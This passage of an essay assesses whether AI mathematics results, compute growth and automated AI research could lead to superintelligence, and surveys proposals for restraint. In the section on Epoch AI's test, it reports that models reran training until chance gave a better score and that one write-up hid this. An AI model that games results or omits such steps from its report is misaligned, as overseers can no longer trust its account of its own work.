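The amount of human help varied. In October people mostly chose the problems and wrote a prompt, though OpenAI says the result on the zeta function's zeros did not come from its standard procedure. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis took months of repeated work guided by an expert. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*, 2026). DeepMind's test doesn't forbid human help, but a system that needed an expert's guidance for every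 hard problem would not be outperforming experts on its own.

AI is now better than any single mathematician at settling precisely stated problems across many areas at once. It may also be better than DeepMind's hypothetical organisation, though we can't tell from the record. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, build theories and explain them to one another. The explanation in the Unique Games paper, at least, was far below the standard of a good human author.

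### Theoretical physics

If mathematical ability carries over to other fields, theoretical physics should be among the first, because so much of it is calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations. It got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. Graders had at first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

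This is very strong performance. The model matched experts at a tiny fraction of the cost, and was sometimes more accurate. But every problem was well defined and had a final answer to compare with, so the physicists had already decided what to calculate. The model also didn't have to think of the right kind of law to fit its data, the step at which agents often failed in the artificial worlds of *Unsatz*. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, so the test couldn't show whether the model can solve problems that experts can't.

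### Does training on mathematics help elsewhere?

The best models have improved in many fields at once, but this is weak evidence of transfer. Developers train them on law, medicine and office work as well as mathematics, so a model that gets better at both mathematics and law may have learned each separately. Researchers can check for transfer by training a model on mathematics alone and testing it in another field.

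In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly available models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not gained much in other areas. They then trained versions of one 14-billion-parameter model on the same kind of mathematical problems. Reinforcement learning improved performance in other areas too, while fine-tuning on worked solutions often made the model forget general skills. If this holds for larger models, gains in mathematics carry over to other areas more easily when a model learns from its own attempts than when it imitates worked solutions.

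How far a model's gains in mathematics carry over to other fields seems to depend on what it already knows about those fields. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on 92,000 problems from six areas, all with answers that a program could check. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science, which appear often in pretraining data, even when they trained on problems from other areas. To improve at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, which appear less often, they needed practice in the area itself.

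If that pattern holds, law and medicine might benefit from mathematical training because people have written so much about them, while running a restaurant might not. But neither study tested expert work in these fields or showed transfer at a superhuman level, and both used models that are now old and small. A model might learn from mathematics to check its steps and abandon bad approaches, which would help a mediocre lawyer a great deal but an excellent one very little.

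Results in practical work are mixed. AI has matched teams of top human forecasters and found many flaws in the Linux kernel. Genewein and colleagues also mention groups of AI agents that hold tournaments between hypotheses about new medical uses for existing drugs, though a laboratory still has to test the winning hypothesis. Models can't yet edit Patel's videos, however.

### Rewards from rubrics

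Where no verifier exists, developers can write a rubric instead of relying on transfer. Another model scores each answer against the rubric, and the total is used as the reward. For a question about chest pain, the rubric might give points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and for asking about other symptoms, and take points away for recommending a dangerous drug.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model on medical and scientific questions, rewarding answers according to rubrics. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the model scored up to about 30% better than models trained on a judge's single overall rating. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve work that no program can mark right or wrong.

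The result is weaker evidence that AI can go beyond doctors. HealthBench uses rubrics that doctors wrote, so a high score means doing what doctors already consider good. If the best treatment were one that no doctor had thought of, neither the training nor the test would reward it. Under strong optimisation, a model can also learn to satisfy a rubric without giving better answers. Rubrics look like a good way to bring AI up to expert level in many fields, but probably not much further.

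### Special, or merely first?

On one reading of the record, mathematics is a special case because a wrong proof harms nobody and a checker can easily reject it. If a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 3,000 attempts, and a proof checker will pick out the correct proofs. If the checker were replaced with a judge that accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones, the judge would accept an average of 3 right answers and 150 wrong ones, so about 98% of the answers it accepted would be wrong. In medicine, acting on those answers could also kill people.

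Besides having answers that can be checked, mathematical problems can be stated completely in writing, whereas a doctor or a manager often lacks facts that nobody has recorded. OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May. Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, cites Cal Newport's observation that its developers had tuned it to reason at length in writing. That tuning should help most when all the relevant facts are written down.

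On the other reading, mathematics merely came first, because developers could measure progress there and chose to work on it, and the same methods may work in other fields. After an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said it had not relied on "narrow, task-specific methodology" (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*).

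The way the 2026 proofs were produced gives this reading some support. Formal checking can take a lot of work. Epoch AI reports that the proof about unit distances was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical language but took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it used a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised. For the ten results in August, the model found its arguments first and wrote the Lean versions afterwards, so it must have been able to judge fairly well whether an argument worked before any checker confirmed it. Verifiers may well have helped to train that ability, but it could also be useful in fields that have no verifier.

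The Unique Games paper suggests that superhuman results in mathematics may not carry over to other fields. Its proof went beyond what any person had managed, but it was dreadfully written. A computer can check whether a proof is valid but has no comparable test of whether it is clear. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI tried hard to make the model write well, and the model could answer Moshkovitz's questions about the paper. Even so, this is what one would expect if superhuman ability appeared only where there was a reliable test to train against.

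The evidence so far fits a mixture of the two. AI has become competent well beyond mathematics, and in some areas it matches the best experts. But it has so far surpassed people by as much as it did with the Riemann proof only where a proof checker, a set of tests or the rules of a game can identify success. Williams thinks AI may go on solving the hardest problems in mathematics while it "struggle[s] to plan a wedding or produce a podcast".

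### A prediction from 2025

In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis predicted that reinforcement learning would "not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". Ruthenis thought that longer reasoning and feedback from AI judges might help in other fields, but only by a fixed amount, and that models would be reliable at particular tasks and fail badly outside them.

Ruthenis was wrong about the fields where results are easy to check. Ruthenis expected that more reasoning would probably not lead to "math being solved", doubted that it would bring major shifts even in such fields, and expected reports of AI producing innovations by itself to turn out misleading or cherry-picked. Mathematics isn't finished, but the results of 2026 go far beyond these predictions. Ruthenis also wrote that software agents broke down once a program became complex enough, but an AI system has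 since translated a program of 500,000 lines.

The central prediction has held up better, though it is too strong if taken literally, since rubrics have improved medical answers and the training experiments found some transfer. It still holds for superhuman ability, because nobody has shown a large lead over experts in a field without a good verifier. The forecasting results don't refute this. A forecast can't be checked when a model makes it, but it can be checked after the event, and developers can train on questions whose answers are already known.

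Ruthenis also wrote that if mathematics were solved, the consequences would be hard to estimate and "might invalidate the rest of my predictions". That condition has nearly been met, so even Ruthenis would now have reason to be less confident in the rest of the forecast.

### What would decide it

A decisive test of whether superhuman results carry over from mathematics needs a field where developers had no reliable score to train on, but where outsiders can eventually check which answers were right. Without that check, nobody could recognise a superhuman result. The search for new uses of existing drugs would qualify, provided the developers didn't use laboratory results in reinforcement learning.

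A company could train a copy of a base model with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming alone. The base model, the trained copy and a team of leading biologists would each receive the same data on a type of tumour and name 100 existing drugs that might slow its growth. Independent laboratories would then test all the drugs without knowing who had chosen them.

If 10 of the biologists' drugs worked, 10 of the base model's and 30 of the trained copy's, the difference would be very unlikely to be luck, and the trained copy's extra skill must have come from mathematics and programming. A few results like this in unrelated fields would be strong evidence that mathematics was only the first field to see superhuman results. If instead the trained copy continued to do only as well as the biologists through several generations of models, while each generation solved mathematical problems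 that the last could not, the case that mathematics is special would be hard to reject.

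## Will computing power and research productivity hold out?

Even if skill carries over from mathematics to other fields, developers will still need enough computing power to train better systems and enough good ideas about how to use it. Both have grown exponentially for years. Computing power depends on chips, money and electricity, all of which could run short. Ideas might get harder to find, although AI can increasingly help look for them.

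### Effective compute

Genewein and colleagues combine three trends from the past decade. Each year, a dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies have spent about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third. Effective compute, computing power multiplied by improvements in algorithms, has therefore grown 11.25-fold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3). They round this down to 10, which gives a 100,000-fold increase over five years.

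| What continues | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| All three trends | 11.25× | 180,000× |
| Hardware and algorithms, with flat spending | 4.5× | 1,800× |
| The same, but algorithms improve half as fast | 2.6× | 120× |
| Hardware only | 1.5× | 7.6× |

Flat spending would therefore still allow a lot of growth. Genewein and colleagues cautiously assume fourfold growth a year in this case. At that rate, a task that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $1,000 in ten years, so things that only the richest companies can now do with AI would become cheap.

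The third row is there because the trends may not be independent. Forethought suggests that algorithms might improve only half as fast if the computing power used for training stopped growing, since some improvements work better in larger training runs. In that case, a halt in spending growth would slow software progress too.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several. One estimate for pretraining is a factor of 3 a year, while two that cover the whole training process are 3.5 and 10. Another is 1.5 for small models and 2.5 for the largest.

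None of these figures measures AI's ability. If every tenfold increase in effective compute improves AI by the same amount, exponential growth in computing produces only steady progress. Genewein and colleagues think the result could be anything from steady progress to exponential growth in ability.

### Money, chips and electricity

Spending is the trend least likely to last. A company that spends $10 billion on computing this year and increases its spending 2.5-fold every year will be spending nearly $1 trillion a year in five years. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate from Epoch AI that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, which would be fast enough to keep up. But investors fund most of this spending, so growth could stop well before it reached any technical limit if they lost confidence.

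Genewein and colleagues cite another Epoch AI estimate that the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Extra chips are less useful if they have to wait for data from one another, and Genewein and colleagues warn that connections between thousands of chips may become a serious bottleneck as models grow.

Electricity supply is harder to expand quickly than spending. If the computing done per unit of electricity improves as fast as the computing done per dollar, electricity use would grow in line with spending. A developer that needs one gigawatt today would then need almost 100 gigawatts in five years, about the output of 100 large nuclear reactors. Genewein and colleagues also mention shortages of suitable sites and rare earths. They note that data centres in orbit might ease some of these problems, but rocket launches and falling debris could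 damage the atmosphere.

I don't expect all three trends to last another five years, but superintelligence may be possible even if they end. Whether software could keep improving on roughly the chips that already exist matters more.

### When AI does the research

A simple model shows what this depends on. Let S be the level of software, measured by its efficiency, and E the amount of research effort:

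growth rate of S = constant × Eᵃ ÷ Sᵇ

The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. E is then proportional to S, and the growth rate is proportional to S^(a−b). Progress accelerates only if *a* is greater than *b*. The table assumes that *a* is 0.6 and that the first doubling takes six months.

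| b | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 45 months |
| 0.6 | 100% | 60 months |
| 0.75 | 111% | 100 months |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. In the top row, progress accelerates, but the ten doublings still take nearly four years. The starting speed can matter more than the acceleration. If automation suddenly multiplied research effort by ten, growth would become about four times as fast, and the ten doublings would take only 25 months even in the bottom row.

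Taken literally, the top row implies infinitely many doublings within seven and a half years, which is impossible. Genewein and colleagues expect growth to level off long before then, and cite the philosopher David Thorstad, who regards sustained accelerating growth as a strong assumption. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad objects that ideas get harder to find, that one slow part of a process can hold back the rest, and that exponential growth in hardware has often brought only steady gains in performance. These are good objections to growth that accelerates indefinitely, but they are weaker against a burst of ten doublings that then fades, which might or might not be enough to produce superintelligence.

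### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence is a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity falls as fields mature. Genewein and colleagues cite its estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s.

This figure shows only that *b* is above zero, though people often use it to argue against an intelligence explosion. An 18-fold increase in researchers is about four doublings, and over the same period the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. In the model, when growth is steady, *a*/*b* equals the growth of the technology divided by the growth of the research effort, so here it is about five. At that ratio, progress would have accelerated if chips had been able to do all the research. The calculation is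 rough because it ignores the growing cost of laboratories and equipment.

AI software looks much closer to the borderline. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also tripled, so *a*/*b* is about 1. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in a 2025 analysis, with 1.2 in the middle. That range includes both strong acceleration and a rapid slowdown.

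### Experiments on a fixed number of chips

So far the model includes only researchers, but they also need computing power to test their ideas. If the number of chips is fixed, a better algorithm can provide more AI researchers but no more chips for their experiments.

Suppose researchers and experimental computing are equally important, so that E is proportional to the square root of each. Doubling S then raises E by only 41%. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, the growth rate varies as S^(0.3−0.5), and each doubling takes 115% as long as the last instead of 93%. Progress would accelerate only if experimental computing had less than a sixth of the weight. If extra researchers were useless without extra experiments, E would stop growing and each doubling would take 141% as long as the last.

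Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can replace computing power. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages, to examine how far the companies shifted from staff to chips. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1 if one input can largely replace the other, and near 0 if adding more of one is useless without more of the other.

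Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58, which would allow an explosion if *a* exceeded *b*. But as models grow, a realistic test of a new idea may need a larger experiment. When they counted experiments close to the size of the largest models, instead of raw computing power, their estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In that case, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

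The data cannot settle which estimate is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. The two figures may define research differently, but the later estimate implies 27 times as much research computing relative to training.

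Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments would be the best way to improve it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

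AI could also learn more from the computing power it has. If tests at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted full-size results, the same chips could run 1,000 times as many tests. Choosing experiments more wisely would also help, and researchers have begun to measure whether AI can do that.

### Two tests of AI researchers

Two studies published in October 2026 seem to disagree about how good AI is at AI research.

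In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of "research taste", the ability to design experiments and interpret the results. They set eight problems, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The AI being tested proposed experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same one every time, ran them on a single chip for up to 40 hours of computing. They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits.

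They then compared how much computing each needed to reach the same score. If the best expert took 40 hours and a model took 20, the model's multiplier would be 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

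*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither had seen the paper describing the human method. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Sol seems to have copied older techniques to create it. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

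Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their reasoning identified this as misleading. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeated runs. People would therefore have to check such work carefully, which reduces the time it saves.

The results differ mainly because Epoch AI's test specifically required a new method, whereas good combinations of known techniques were enough to do well on TasteVal. TasteVal's problems also came with a clear score, usually available within ten minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality. None of these, and none of the experts' submissions, contained a component that was new to the literature.

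When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be chance, but it is consistent with *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which reports that agents can make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but not yet on more open-ended ones.

The human standards differed too. TasteVal compared AI with experts who had the same limited resources, whereas Epoch AI compared it with a method that people had published because it worked. Most research ideas fail, so many human teams might also have found nothing as good in 3,000 hours.

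Newer models explain less of the difference. Epoch AI also tried GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the paper in training, and neither fully matched its results. Carrying out a known idea was evidently still difficult for them. Epoch AI tested only one problem, though, and Owen and Bye say that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

The studies suggest that AI can already improve a well-defined part of the training process more efficiently than good researchers, but that nobody has yet shown it inventing the next major method. It is unclear how far AI can advance through such improvements without also inventing major methods. Genewein and colleagues note that most gains in algorithmic efficiency have come from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

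### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI would have to help with research for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If *a*/*b* is 1, those 4.5 points must roughly double research productivity, an increase of about 15% per point.

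They estimate the actual figure at around 9% per point, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research productivity by only about 50%, which is too little for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They stress that the estimate is very rough and that the effect has been getting stronger. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported roughly fourfold gains with a more recent model.

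TasteVal accounts for an effect this estimate left out, which is that better-chosen experiments make the same chips more productive. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that, with this effect included, a fully automated laboratory would pass the threshold under most of Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions. If a third of the research budget still went to people, the laboratory would pass under far fewer of those assumptions, and under none if experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

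A loop could also start and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times cheaper reduces the total cost by 45%, and making it free would only halve it. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the loop needs AI to be good only at improving algorithms. It could therefore accelerate and still produce a system that was not much better at law or medicine, and such a system would not be a superintelligence.

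*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI that is cheaper to run from AI that can do more of the tasks in research. In its model the tasks depend on one another, so cheaper AI cannot fully make up for a task that only people can do. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, so it cannot show whether such shortages would prevent an intelligence explosion.

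Public discoveries don't yet show a general acceleration. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had sped up sharply and mathematical discovery somewhat, but it found no dramatic change in the discovery of optimisations, the category closest to AI research. The paper predates the mathematical results of October and November, and companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret.

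OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated in July that none of the models it covered had reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Models have advanced since then, and by November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### What this does to the forecasts

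Small changes in these estimates shift forecasts substantially. Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured rate of improvement into the AI Futures Project's model, using the assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters. The chance that better research taste alone would make progress keep accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. The median forecast for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance that it would arrive before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%.

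They call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The calculation assumes that a trend measured on one chip applies to the largest experiments. It also assumes that AI is improving just as fast at choosing which problems to work on, which TasteVal didn't test. The trend is less than a year old.

Ege Erdil, who has studied the returns to software research, expects slower progress. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

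Interconnects suggested in 2025 that another sign would be companies moving chips from serving customers to research. They would have a strong reason to do this if a little more computing power for research really brought explosive progress. In ten of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, this trade-off came up as a reason to keep research-capable AI inside the company. But the pressure to earn revenue and satisfy investors came up in another ten, so a company might continue to serve customers even if it expected explosive progress.

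### Deliberate restraint

People could also decide not to build superintelligence. That would not change whether it is technically possible, and a later government or company could reverse the decision.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely. Genewein and colleagues report the opposing argument that limits on AI progress would delay advances in medicine, climate science and the economy.

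Other proposals target self-improvement. Field and colleagues quote a statement from an international meeting of scientists in Beijing: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". Of the 25 researchers they interviewed, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers were divided over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers, but almost all favoured more transparency.

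Existing rules regulate powerful models without banning superintelligence. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of training compute to identify general-purpose models that face extra duties, such as evaluations and incident reports. Better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold. Suppose a rule covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer could train an equally capable model three years later with about 4 × 10²³ operations, and the rule would not apply to it.

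Secrecy could weaken the rules further. Seventeen of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. A law that required tests only before public release would not cover those systems.

Competition also discourages restraint. Genewein and colleagues write that countries and companies that adopt powerful technologies tend to gain influence over those that refuse, and warn that development could move to places with weaker rules. They think coordinated international limits may be unrealistic, but a serious accident could change public opinion and the law enough to stop further scaling.

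Whether anyone could enforce a halt depends partly on where progress comes from. If superintelligence needs 100 gigawatts of new data centres, governments will easily see who is building them. Work towards it will be much harder to detect if better software on existing chips is enough.
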